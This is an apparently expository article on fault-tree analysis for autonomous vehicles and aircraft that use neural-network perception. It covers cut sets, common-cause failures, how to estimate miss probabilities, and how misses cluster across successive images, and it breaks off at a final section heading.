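# Fault-tree analysis for autonomous systems with neural-network perception: component failure probabilities and common causes

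## How a fault tree combines failure probabilities

Fault-tree analysis is a safety engineering method for finding out how a system can fail and how likely it is to do so. The analyst picks one undesired event, such as an engine failure or a train running into an obstacle, and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. In the resulting diagram, called a fault tree, logic gates connect the undesired event at the top with component failures at the bottom. Once each component failure has a probability, the analyst can use the tree to calculate the probability of the undesired event.

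Engineers developed fault-tree analysis for components such as relays, valves and pumps. Cars, trains and aircraft now also use neural networks, programs that learn from examples, to recognise obstacles in camera images and other sensor data, so a safety analysis of such a vehicle has to include the network in the tree. The arithmetic is the same as for a pump, but it usually relies on the assumption that components fail independently, which is much harder to defend for two networks than for two pumps.

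An early Boeing report credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with the idea of fault-tree analysis, in 1962, and mentions that Boeing used it on the Minuteman missile. Ericson (1999) dates it to about 1961 and names H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs as its developers. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, W. E. Vesely developed a theory for calculating failure likelihoods and frequencies almost ten years later. Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981) wrote up the method for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in *Fault Tree Handbook*, and Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) revised it for NASA in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back, which discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986.

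### Events and gates

The undesired event is the *top event*. It has to be specific, and Stamatelatos and colleagues advise defining success first. If a cooling system succeeds when two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, the top event is that two pumps fail to start or to keep running for that long.

The *basic events* at the other end of the tree are failures that are given a probability and not broken down further. Analysts choose how far down to go, and Vesely and colleagues put the limit at component failures for which data are obtainable. In practice, a neural network is therefore treated as a single component, because engineers can count how often it overlooks an obstacle but have no failure rates for its millions of parameters.

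Every event in the tree either occurs or does not. The tree covers only its own top event and the causes that the analyst judged realistic, so the calculated probability excludes failures from causes the analyst left out.

The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. For two inputs A and B the probabilities are

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

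P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

These hold in every case. Independence means that the occurrence of A leaves the probability of B unchanged, so that P(B given A) is simply P(B), and then

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

At an OR gate, the plain sum P(A) + P(B) is never too low, however A and B are related. At an AND gate, the product P(A) × P(B) can be far too low if A and B are wrongly assumed to be independent. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the extreme case in which B occurs whenever A does, so the output probability is P(A). If A and B each have a probability of 1 in 1,000, the product is 1 in 1,000,000, but the true output probability is 1 in 1,000.

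A *voting gate* lies between AND and OR (the NASA handbook has "combination gate"). Its output occurs if at least k of its n inputs occur. If the inputs are independent and each has probability p, the number of them that occur follows the binomial distribution, and

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. For the cooling system above, k is 2 and n is 3, and the sum comes to 3p²(1 − p) + p³. Pumps that each fail with probability 0.01 give a system that fails with probability of about 0.0003. Setting k to 1 turns the voting gate into an OR gate, and setting k to n turns it into an AND gate. The inputs need not be separate machines, either. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, applies the formula to a single network that has to recognise an airport sign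 in at least 6 of 12 successive images.

### Minimal cut sets

In most larger trees, the same basic event appears in several places because one power supply or computer serves several components. Multiplying and adding probabilities gate by gate then gives wrong answers. Analysts instead reduce the tree to its *minimal cut sets*. A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, and it is minimal if removing any one event makes it insufficient.

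The NASA handbook illustrates this with a water supply in which two parallel pumps feed one valve. No water arrives if the valve fails closed, or if both pumps fail to run. The minimal cut sets are therefore {valve} and {pump 1, pump 2}. According to the handbook, inspecting the drawing gives the same result for a system this small. Some large trees have more than a million minimal cut sets, so a computer has to find them.

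The reduction uses Boolean algebra, the algebra of events, in which "+" stands for OR and "·" for AND. Suppose that a tree has an AND gate over two branches, and that event X appears in both of them:

(X + Y) · (X + Z) = X·X + X·Z + Y·X + Y·Z

"X and X" is the same event as X, so X·X = X. The terms X·Z and Y·X add nothing, because X alone already brings about the output. What remains is

(X + Y) · (X + Z) = X + Y·Z

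An event combined with itself is the same event (X·X = X), so its probability doesn't change. Multiplying a probability of 0.001 by itself, however, gives 0.000001. Analysts therefore need to simplify a tree with repeated events algebraically before calculating with probabilities.

A repeated event must have the same name everywhere in the tree. If one component appears under two names, the two copies do not merge, and the calculation at an AND gate counts a single failure as two. Stamatelatos and colleagues identify this as the critical requirement for naming, and add that renaming events in a finished tree is difficult and tends to introduce errors.

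With the cut sets in hand the numbers are easy. The probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities of its members, if they are independent. The top event occurs when at least one cut set does, and its probability is roughly the sum over all of them:

P(top event) ≈ P(M₁) + P(M₂) + … + P(Mₙ)

This *rare-event approximation* leaves out the chance that two cut sets occur together, so its result is slightly too high. According to the handbook, it is accurate as long as the basic events have probabilities below 0.1. Analysts who need the exact figure can use a binary decision diagram, which splits the same logic into paths that cannot occur together, so their probabilities can be added.

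A list of minimal cut sets is useful even before failure probabilities are assigned. A set with only one member is a single point of failure. A set whose members are all alike, such as two valves of the same make, is suspect because one manufacturing defect could disable both.

### Per encounter and per hour

A pump that runs continuously has a failure rate, λ, in failures per hour. The probability that it fails within t hours is

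P = 1 − e^(−λt)

which is close to λt as long as λt stays below 0.1. A relief valve works differently. It does nothing until the pressure rises, and what matters is the probability that it fails to lift at that moment. Reliability engineers call this a probability per demand.

Obstacle detection resembles the relief valve. The demand is an *encounter*, one occasion on which an object is present and the vehicle has to detect it, and the natural measure is the probability of overlooking the object in one encounter. Safety targets, though, are often in dangerous failures per hour, a quantity known as the *hazard rate*. The frequency of encounters links the two:

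hazard rate = encounters per hour × probability of failure per encounter

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*, make this conversion for a driverless freight train. They assume that an obstacle, or a stretch of degraded sensor data, occurs twice in 24 hours, and that one detection module fails in 0.0016 of these cases. The hazard rate is 2/24 × 0.0016, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. (The paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵ for this product, which does not follow from its own inputs. Its final result does.)

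Pai instead derives a target for one detection from a target for a whole flight. The system warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. The safety assessment allows a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight for missed signs, and because an average flight encounters two such signs, Pai uses half of that, 2 × 10⁻⁴.

Either way, the frequency of encounters becomes part of the safety claim. The same network has ten times the hazard rate on a line with ten times as many obstacles.

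The inputs of an AND gate have to be probabilities for the same occasion, because multiplying two hourly rates gives a number "per hour squared", which is not a failure rate. A hardware fault with an hourly rate therefore enters a per-encounter tree as the probability that the fault is present when the vehicle meets the obstacle, which is roughly the rate multiplied by how long the fault lasts. For example, if a computer fails once in 100,000 hours and the vehicle needs six minutes to detect the failure and stop, the computer is out of action for about one encounter in a million.

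### Why designers add a second channel

A detection network receives an image or a laser scanner's distance measurements and returns a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as "pedestrian". Pai counts a response as a hit if it is entirely correct, including the position and label, and any other response as a miss if a sign is in view. Additional software usually collects the responses to several images before it confirms a detection.

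A *channel* is the path from the sensor through this software to a confirmed detection. A *miss* is a false negative, in which an object is present but the channel does not report it. A false alarm, which makes a vehicle brake when no object is present, needs a separate fault tree. Because a trained network always gives the same output for the same input, the probability of a miss must come from variation in the inputs.

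For obstacle detection on freight trains, Gleirscher and colleagues use a target of at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. This corresponds to safety integrity level 3, the second strictest of the four levels in the standards for safety-related electronics. They justify the target by the small number of people a freight train puts at risk. In aviation, the International Federation of Airworthiness gives a general objective of less than one accident in ten million hours, which is also 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large aircraft could suffer a fatal failure in about 100 ways, so each may contribute only 10⁻⁹ per hour.

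A single perception channel falls far short of this target. Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published results in 2023 that neither neural networks nor conventional image processing would misclassify fewer than 2 in 100 obstacles. At two obstacles a day, a miss probability of 0.02 gives 1.7 × 10⁻³ dangerous misses per hour, about 17,000 times the target. To meet the target on its own, a channel could miss no more than about one obstacle in 800,000.

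Their answer is to add channels. Each of their modules has two, one with a neural network and one with conventional image processing, and the train treats the track as blocked as soon as either of them reports an obstacle. (They label this design "2-out-of-2", because both channels must agree that the track is clear. Other engineers would count the channels that suffice to stop the train, and call it "1-out-of-2".) If each channel misses 0.04 of all obstacles and the misses are independent, both miss with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, which is the figure for one module above. Three such modules, again independent and again with any one of them able to stop the train, give

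2/24 × 0.0016³ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

and that is far below the target. Not one of the six channels in this calculation detects more than 96% of obstacles. All the rest of the safety comes from multiplication. Stamatelatos and colleagues would not take such a result at face value: they call top-event probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious", and read them as a sign that the tree lacks some likelier way to fail.

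Regulation is another reason for redundancy. US airworthiness rule 14 CFR 25.1309, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and that it not result from a single failure. A single channel whose loss would be catastrophic cannot meet the second requirement, however reliable it is. Pai writes that in a single-channel architecture, the loss of any one element disables the whole channel.

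### A running example

We use one small example throughout to compare methods. A vehicle has a camera channel and a lidar channel (lidar measures distances with laser pulses), each with its own neural network. Both networks run on the same computer. The vehicle brakes if either channel reports an obstacle. The top event is "obstacle present, no braking". All probabilities are per encounter and are invented round numbers.

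```
T  Obstacle present, no braking
└── AND
    ├── Camera channel reports nothing
    │   └── OR
    │       ├── C  camera network misses       1 in 1,000
    │       └── S  shared computer fault       1 in 1,000,000
    └── Lidar channel reports nothing
        └── OR
            ├── L  lidar network misses        1 in 1,000
            └── S  shared computer fault       1 in 1,000,000
```

The tree has three basic events, and S appears twice. It leaves out worn brakes, broken sensors and much else that a real analysis would need.

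Consider first what happens if the analyst works upwards gate by gate. Each branch has a probability of 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.001001. Multiplying the two branches at the AND gate gives about 1.002 × 10⁻⁶, which looks reassuring, since the shared computer seems to have added almost nothing to the 10⁻⁶ from the two networks. The product consists of four terms:

| Term | Probability in the multiplication |
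|---|---|
| C·L | 10⁻⁶ |
| C·S | 10⁻⁹ |
| S·L | 10⁻⁹ |
| S·S | 10⁻¹² |

The multiplication in the last row is wrong because it treats the shared computer as two computers that must both fail. There is only one, so S·S equals S, which has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The result of 1.002 × 10⁻⁶ would be correct if each channel had its own computer.

Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets puts this right:

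T = (C + S) · (L + S) = C·L + S

The structure is that of the water supply, with the networks as the pumps and the computer as the valve. The rare-event approximation gives

P(T) ≈ 0.001 × 0.001 + 0.000001 = 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁶

The exact value is lower by 10⁻¹², the chance that both cut sets occur in the same encounter.

Gate-by-gate multiplication was wrong only by a factor of two here, but the error grows as the networks improve. If each network missed 1 encounter in 10,000, the correct total would be 1.01 × 10⁻⁶, but gate-by-gate multiplication would give 1.02 × 10⁻⁸, about a hundred times too low. The error grows because better networks make the computer the main source of failure, and gate-by-gate multiplication omits almost all of the computer's contribution.

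To compare the example with an hourly target, suppose that the vehicle meets obstacles as rarely as the freight train, twice in 24 hours. Its hazard rate is then 2/24 × 2 × 10⁻⁶, or about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With only one channel, the rate would be about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, so the second channel reduces it by a factor of 500, to slightly above 10⁻⁷. Separate computers would reduce it further, to 8.4 × 10⁻⁸. A car in a city meets far more than two obstacles a day, so it would need much smaller failure probabilities per encounter to reach the same target.

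The total of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is the sum of two contributions of 10⁻⁶ each. The first is the product of the two networks' miss probabilities, which assumes that the networks miss independently. This means that the lidar network still misses only 1 in 1,000 of the encounters in which the camera network overlooks the obstacle. The second is the probability of a single basic event, the computer fault, and is only as accurate as the estimate for that fault.

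## What the failure probability of a neural network means

In the running example, the camera network has a miss probability of 1 in 1,000 per encounter. For a pump, such a number reflects worn bearings, defective seals and other physical causes that occur unpredictably. A trained network has no comparable source of randomness, because on working hardware it always gives the same output for the same input. The probability of a miss is therefore either 0 or 1 for any single input, and the 1 in 1,000 can only describe how often the network receives inputs that lead to a miss.

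Pai turns this into a definition. Let Pr(x) be the probability that the network, in use, receives the input x. Let 1(x) be an indicator that equals 1 if the network responds wrongly to x and 0 if it responds correctly. Then

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) × Pr(x), summed over all possible inputs x

The sum adds the probabilities Pr(x) that the vehicle meets each input the network gets wrong. If inputs arrive at random with these probabilities, the sum is the long-run share of wrong responses.

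Machine-learning researchers call this quantity the *generalization error*, the average penalty a network incurs on inputs drawn from the population it will face. Under "zero-one loss", one of many possible penalties, a wrong response scores 1 and a right one scores 0. This is the indicator above, and Pai's proof that the two quantities are equal consists of little more than this substitution. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) had already written down the same sum in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* and equated it with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems.

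The distribution Pr(x) is the *operating profile*. For the basic event C in the fault tree, the sum runs over whole encounters rather than single images, and an obstacle is present in all of them. Suppose that 90% of encounters happen in dry air and 10% in spray from other vehicles, and that the camera network misses 1 obstacle in 2,000 in the dry and 11 in 2,000 in spray. Then

0.9 × 0.0005 + 0.1 × 0.0055 = 0.001

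Now move the vehicle to a wetter region, where 30% of encounters happen in spray:

0.7 × 0.0005 + 0.3 × 0.0055 = 0.002

The network's failure probability has doubled even though none of its parameters have changed. In the running example, this raises the top event from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶, even if spray does not affect the lidar. Retraining changes the other factor in the sum, because the new version gets a different set of inputs wrong, so an estimate for the old version does not carry over. The estimate applies to one network under one operating profile. Pai adds that profiles drift, so the estimate holds only while the profile stays stable.

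### Hardware failures, software faults and performance insufficiencies

A channel can fail to produce a detection for very different reasons. One is a *random hardware failure*, such as a memory chip burning out in the computer. The same images would have led to a detection before the chip burned out, and engineers can estimate the failure rate from the service records of many identical chips.

A *software fault* is a mistake in the program. For example, a programmer might confuse two coordinates, so the program discards every object to the left of the vehicle. Every copy of the software does this whenever an object is on the left, and correcting one line of code fixes it.

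In a *performance insufficiency*, the chip works and the code does what its designers intended, but the network still fails to detect, for example, a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van in heavy rain. The van and the rain are *triggering conditions*.

Safety engineers call software faults and other design errors *systematic* because they recur whenever the same circumstances recur. A performance insufficiency is also systematic in this sense, but it is much harder to remove. Training on more pictures of half-hidden pedestrians may fix this particular miss but introduce others. Training also cannot remove all of the error. Zhao and colleagues split the generalization error into a part due to imperfect training, a part due to the limits of the chosen network design, and the Bayes error, which no classifier can avoid because the data are ambiguous. For example, two people may label the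 same blurred image differently.

### What the standards put a number on

Aviation engineers calculate failure probabilities only for hardware. DO-178C, the guideline for airborne software, calls for a development process whose rigour increases with the severity of what could go wrong, and it deliberately avoids failure probabilities. Fault trees under ARP4761A, the recommended practice for aircraft safety assessment, therefore have no basic events for errors in conventional software. The European railway standard EN 50129 similarly assigns a rate to random hardware failures and a safety integrity level, with matching development measures, to systematic failures. Software can still fail in both industries. The development process is supposed to make failure unlikely enough, but neither industry quantifies how unlikely that is.

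Pai keeps to this rule for conventional software but puts the network's misses into the tree, and calls that a departure from conventional practice. Pai defends this partly on the grounds that the tree only sets a requirement for the network and does not prove that the network meets it. This only postpones the difficulty, because somebody must eventually check the requirement against a measured number.

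Car makers work with several documents, but often none of them covers the failure probability that a fault tree needs. Under ISO 26262, which covers faults in hardware and software, developers take the specification of the vehicle's behaviour as given and are expected to resolve every error they find. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind a BMW system for motorway traffic jams. It argues that the ISO 26262 approach cannot work for perception, because no perception system will meet a requirement such as "detect every pedestrian within 50 metres" with certainty, however long its developers keep correcting it.

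ISO 21448 covers components that work as built but are still not good enough. It rejects treating these "functional insufficiencies" as faults. For cars that drive without constant supervision, it suggests breaking the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle down into performance targets for components, but according to Werling and colleagues it is vague about how to do so. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 to machine learning, but assumes that the targets already exist. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) notes that neither older standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks, and considers ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning.

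As of late 2026, the documents that might settle what a neural network's failure probability means are mostly drafts. In aviation, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a guideline for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. A committee presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, and treats the hardware it runs on as random. It also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted error. The first statement seems to rule out a network that misses 1 obstacle in 1,000, but the two are consistent if "correct" means that the network stays within its permitted error rate.

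The draft covers only networks that stop learning before use, and only up to assurance level C, which excludes functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee was aiming for June 2026, but the working group's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists 31 December 2026 as the target.

The European aviation regulator EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and a third issue of its AI concept paper in June 2026. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) recommends asking applicants how their evidence about an AI system links to the safety assessment. *AI Safety*, a paper on the failure modes of binary classifiers, reports that an earlier issue of the concept paper already asked for a link between performance metrics and the safety assessment. Pai objects that the earlier issue does not explain how a valid performance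 requirement follows from a safety target, which leaves the applicant to work that out.

The current edition of IEC 61508 is the second, from 2010. The draft scope of the third, as published by BSI, the British standards body, covers two classes of AI software. Existing safety standards are adequate to assess Class I software. Class II software needs extra methods, and the draft refers to a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for these requirements. Voting on the second part of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, according to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-2 ED3*, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists publication for early 2027. The specification for Class II is further behind. Its volume of examples was at the comment stage in April 2026, according to *ISO/IEC TS 22440-3 ED1*, an entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute.

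### The dispute over probabilities for systematic failures

There are three reasons for the reluctance in these standards. Developers can find the cause of a systematic failure and should then remove it, but writing "1 in 1,000" next to it looks like permission to leave it in. The number is also of little use on a particular occasion. In the example above, a vehicle driving through spray has a miss probability of 0.0055, not 0.001, and in front of one particular obstacle the probability is 0 or 1. Finally, the number depends on an operating profile that nobody knows exactly.

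Defenders of giving a neural network a failure probability reply that its responses may be fixed, but its inputs are not. Which obstacle appears, in what light and behind how much dirt on the lens, is as unpredictable as when a pump shaft will break. The shaft also breaks for a definite reason, and engineers use a failure rate because they don't know every flaw in the metal and so can't predict when it will happen. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the controversy over probabilities for conventional software, but argue that claims about machine learning involve inherent uncertainty and are naturally stated as probabilities.

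The advice to find and remove the error is much less useful for a neural network than for conventional software, because retraining tends to shift the misses rather than eliminate them. A careful development process is also harder to substitute for a failure probability. That approach relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, and SAE International and EUROCAE list the lack of such a trace as one of the certification gaps that machine learning creates. If analysts leave the network's misses out of the tree, as they do for conventional software errors, the tree omits a failure that everybody expects.

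The reply is good, but it depends on inputs arriving at random. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a sticker on a vehicle so that the network detects nothing on the road. Such an attacker selects exactly the inputs for which the indicator is 1, so a failure probability measured in ordinary traffic does not cover the attack. The point about spray also stands, because a figure of 0.001 can be right for the year as a whole but more than five times too low on a wet evening.

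### Estimating the number from trials

Nobody can work out the sum directly, because that would take the correct response to every possible input and the probability of meeting it. Engineers take a sample instead. They expose the channel to n encounters from the operating profile, count f misses, and estimate

p ≈ f / n

After a test without any misses, this estimate is zero. A zero in the running example would delete the cut set C·L from the tree, as if the two networks could never miss together. Werling and colleagues warn against using f/n carelessly in further calculations and prefer

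p ≈ (f + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula is a Bayesian estimate that starts from the assumption that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a "uniform prior"). After f misses in n encounters, the updated distribution of p is a beta distribution with parameters f + 1 and n − f + 1, and its mean is (f + 1)/(n + 2). The estimate is 1/2 without any data and moves towards f/n as data accumulate. In the BMW example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters each, so the estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, or roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. (One passage in the paper gives these values ten times too small.) For failures per hour, the corresponding estimate is (f + 1)/T, where T is the test time, so 2,000 hours without a failure give 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

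These estimates are averages, and the true value may well be higher. A safety case often needs a bound instead, such as "at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence". To find out how long a test has to be, suppose that p lies exactly at the bound. The chance of n encounters without a miss is then (1 − p)ⁿ. Once this has fallen to 5%, a test without misses counts as sufficient evidence that p is lower:

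(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For a bound of 1 in 1,000, this means 2,995 encounters without a single miss. If misses do occur, the test has to be longer:

| Misses during the test | Encounters needed to support "at most 1 in 1,000" |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 6,300 |
| 5 | about 10,500 |

A network that only just meets a required miss probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually fail a test that allows no misses in 3,000 obstacles. It will miss three on average and pass only about one time in twenty. Even a network with a tenth of that miss probability will pass only about three times in four.

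A vehicle that meets two obstacles a day needs about four years to meet 3,000. Testing the whole system in the running example against its calculated failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ would take 1.5 million encounters, or about 2,000 years at the same rate. Testing the channels separately and multiplying their failure probabilities is therefore appealing, but it again assumes that the channels fail independently.

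Pai calculates sample sizes with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a measured error rate differs from the true one by more than a tolerance ε. To keep that chance below δ, the test needs

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an airport sign detector with ε = 0.012 and δ = 0.001, the inequality requires 26,393 independent images. It holds whatever the true error rate is, and Pai describes the result as a pessimistic worst case. For rare failures, it requires far more data than necessary. With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it would require 1.8 million encounters, while the 3/p rule requires 3,000.

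Werling and colleagues call the uniform prior generally conservative, since it starts from an average failure probability of 1/2. But Zhao and colleagues warn that it can make the result dangerously optimistic when failures are rare or absent, because it adds unjustified assumptions. They recommend *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which the assessor states only what the evidence from development supports, for example "50% confidence that p is at most 1 in 10,000". The calculation then uses the least favourable distribution that fits this statement.

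For a bound of 1 in 1,000, the least favourable distribution puts half of the belief at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other half just above 1 in 1,000. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 3,270 encounters without a miss, compared with 2,994 with the uniform prior. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence instead of 50%, it takes about 5,700. In this case, the choice of prior changes the length of the test by less than a factor of two.

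A more serious weakness of all these calculations is that they treat every encounter as an independent draw from one unchanging operating profile. A delivery van that passes the same badly lit skip every night for three months has not completed ninety independent trials. Zhao and colleagues think that dependence between successive demands matters little as long as failures are rare, though they want further studies. They regard changes in the operating profile as a major challenge for every safety argument based on field experience.

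### Building the estimate from an operating profile

Waiting for encounters is slow, so engineers also try to describe the operating profile and then test against it. For a rare traffic situation, Werling and colleagues learn the distribution of conditions such as speed and position from fleet data, draw 1,000 cases at random, and re-enact them on a test track.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extend the idea to regions of the input space. Their target is the probability that a classifier mislabels a random input. They look at small regions of similar inputs, estimate what fraction of each region the network gets wrong, and weight the fractions by the operating profile:

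P(misclassification) ≈ Σ (probability of the region) × (fraction misclassified in it), summed over the regions

This definition replaces Pai's indicator with a fraction between 0 and 1. With it, testers can use one labelled image to learn about its whole neighbourhood, by altering the image slightly many times and observing the network's answers. Many robustness tests check only whether any altered image makes the network give a wrong answer. Dong and colleagues consider the fraction more useful in practice, because hardly any network is perfectly robust and every application tolerates some risk.

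The method assumes that the network is fixed and that each region is small enough that all its inputs have the same correct label. Otherwise, the label of the original image would be wrong for some of its altered copies. The most demanding requirement is that the analyst needs the probability of each region, and a camera image has as many dimensions as it has pixel values. A type of vehicle that is absent from the data behind the profile gets little or no weight, however badly the network handles it. Dong and colleagues tried the method on benchmark datasets, simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Their measure concerns classification, so an analyst who uses it for obstacle detection must still decide what counts as a miss.

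Developers usually have the miss rate on a public benchmark at hand, but they cannot use it directly as the probability of a basic event in the tree. The people who assemble a benchmark choose its images for variety or difficulty, not in proportion to how often a given vehicle meets each situation. The camera network of the running example has a miss rate of 0.001 under its operating profile. Its miss rate would be 0.003 on a benchmark in which half of the images showed spray, and 0.0005 on one recorded entirely in the dry.

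Benchmarks also typically count objects in single images, while the fault tree needs counts of whole encounters, in which the vehicle sees the same obstacle many times. They may include a distant parked car that the vehicle would never have to brake for. Developers who have compared versions of a network on a public benchmark for years have in effect tuned the network to it, so Werling and colleagues recommend restricting the development team's access to the validation data.

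Analysts can correct part of the mismatch. If the benchmark has weather labels, they can calculate separate miss rates for dry air and for spray and weight them by the operating profile, which brings the example back to 0.001. This works only for conditions that are labelled and that occur often enough in the benchmark to give a usable miss rate.

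## Misses that repeat from one image to the next

A vehicle photographs an obstacle many times as it approaches, and the channel needs to recognise it in only some of the images. If the misses are independent, a network that misses the obstacle in one image out of ten can give a channel that misses only one encounter in many thousands. But successive images are similar, so a network that overlooks a faded sign in one image will probably overlook it again a tenth of a second later. This dependence lies inside a single basic event, so the fault tree doesn't show it.

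### The aircraft emergency braking system

Pai's airport sign detector shows how such a calculation works. It detects "No Entry" signs, which may mark a one-way taxiway or a road for ground vehicles. A forward-facing camera films the scene, and once the network has found a sign in enough images, further software confirms the detection and a controller alerts the pilots. Pai leaves out the system's automatic braking function. The alert only backs up the pilots, who still look for the signs themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failure of the alert as minor and allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

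The top event of the fault tree is an alert malfunction, either a false alert or a missing one. The cause can be a fault in the cockpit warning system, another random hardware failure, or a controller malfunction, for example because the sign detector gave it a wrong output. Pai concentrates on taxiing with a sign in view. The objective for the detector in that case is again 2 × 10⁻⁴, but per taxi operation.

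The example comes from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024), and Pai corrects it in two places. The paper's fault tree equates a missing alert with a loss of the alert function, but an alert can also fail to appear while all the equipment is running, because the network has missed the sign. The paper also uses a Poisson distribution to derive a permitted miss rate of 0.19 per image with confirmation after 5 detections. Pai finds little justification for the Poisson distribution and uses the binomial formula instead. With the paper's values, this gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice the objective.

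The channel has 12 images in which to detect the sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (15.4 metres per second), and detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign. The pilot needs 3 seconds to react and the aircraft can brake at 6 metres per second squared, so reacting and stopping from top speed take about 66 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for all 12 images.

The software confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order, so the channel fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability p, which makes this a voting gate with k = 7 and n = 12. Under this assumption, the channel's failure probability equals the objective when p = 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires p to be at most 0.1. At p = 0.1, the failure probability is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the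 objective.

### The same miss rate with clustered misses

A limit of 0.1 per image leaves open how the misses are distributed over the signs. Suppose that the network misses 1% of signs in all 12 images, perhaps because they are faded or stand against a low sun. To keep the overall rate at 0.1, it must miss the other signs in about 9.1% of images. These other signs add only 0.000027 to the failure probability, but the channel fails at every one of the 1%:

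0.01 + 0.000027 ≈ 0.01

This is fifty times the objective, although the per-image rate has not changed. The channel can meet its objective only if no more than about 1 sign in 6,700 is of this kind.

With full dependence, the network misses the same tenth of the signs in every image and never misses the rest, so the failure probability is 0.1. The formula multiplies the probabilities of the twelve misses of a sign as if they were separate events, when they amount to a single event. This is the same mistake as with the shared computer in the running example, where S·S = S. Some arrangements are even worse than full dependence. If the network missed each difficult sign in exactly 7 of its 12 images, a per-image miss rate of 0.1 would lose 17% of all signs.

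Misses can also cluster when every sign is detectable in at least some images. A simple model of this is a two-state *Markov chain*, in which the probability of a miss depends on whether the network missed the sign in the previous image. The per-image miss rate is 0.1 in every row of the following table.

| How the misses cluster | Probability of 7 or more misses in 12 | Multiple of the objective |
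|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.25 |
| Markov chain, 0.2 chance that another miss follows a miss | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 |
| Markov chain, 0.5 chance | 0.011 | 54 |
| Markov chain, 0.8 chance | 0.057 | 290 |
| Network misses 1% of signs in every image | 0.010 | 50 |
| Network misses 10% of signs in every image, the rest in none | 0.1 | 500 |

Even mild dependence between misses is enough to violate the objective. If a miss has a 0.5 chance of repeating in the next image, runs of misses last only two images on average, yet the result is about as bad as when the network never detects 1% of signs. A longer window would help with short runs of misses because they end, but more images of the same kind would not help with signs that the network never detects.

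### Setting a requirement and verifying it

Pai acknowledges that the images form a correlated time series, so the network's responses are not independent. Pai defends the independence assumption on the grounds that it is used only to set the requirements. To verify the requirements, testers must use data that contains the real dependence, and Pai rules out the binomial model for that purpose. Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between perfect detection and consistent failure, and concludes that any network that verifiably meets the requirements will also meet the objective.

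Whether this defence works depends on which requirement the testers check. The first of Pai's ten requirements limits the probability of failing to detect a sign to 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. Testers can check it directly by running whole approaches through the channel and counting how often the confirmation fails to appear. The defence works for this requirement because the result includes any dependence between images.

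Other requirements on the list limit the miss rate per image to 0.1, both in use and on the test data. The network that never detects 1% of signs satisfies these, even on real image sequences, and still exceeds the objective by a factor of fifty. The argument about random behaviour does not help, because consistent failure is worse than random failure and a per-image limit does not exclude it. Machine-learning teams are also most likely to report a per-image rate, since standard tools calculate it from any labelled set of images. A safety engineer who accepts that rate as proof carries the assumption of independence from the requirement into the verification, without anybody having decided to do so.

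### How long misses last

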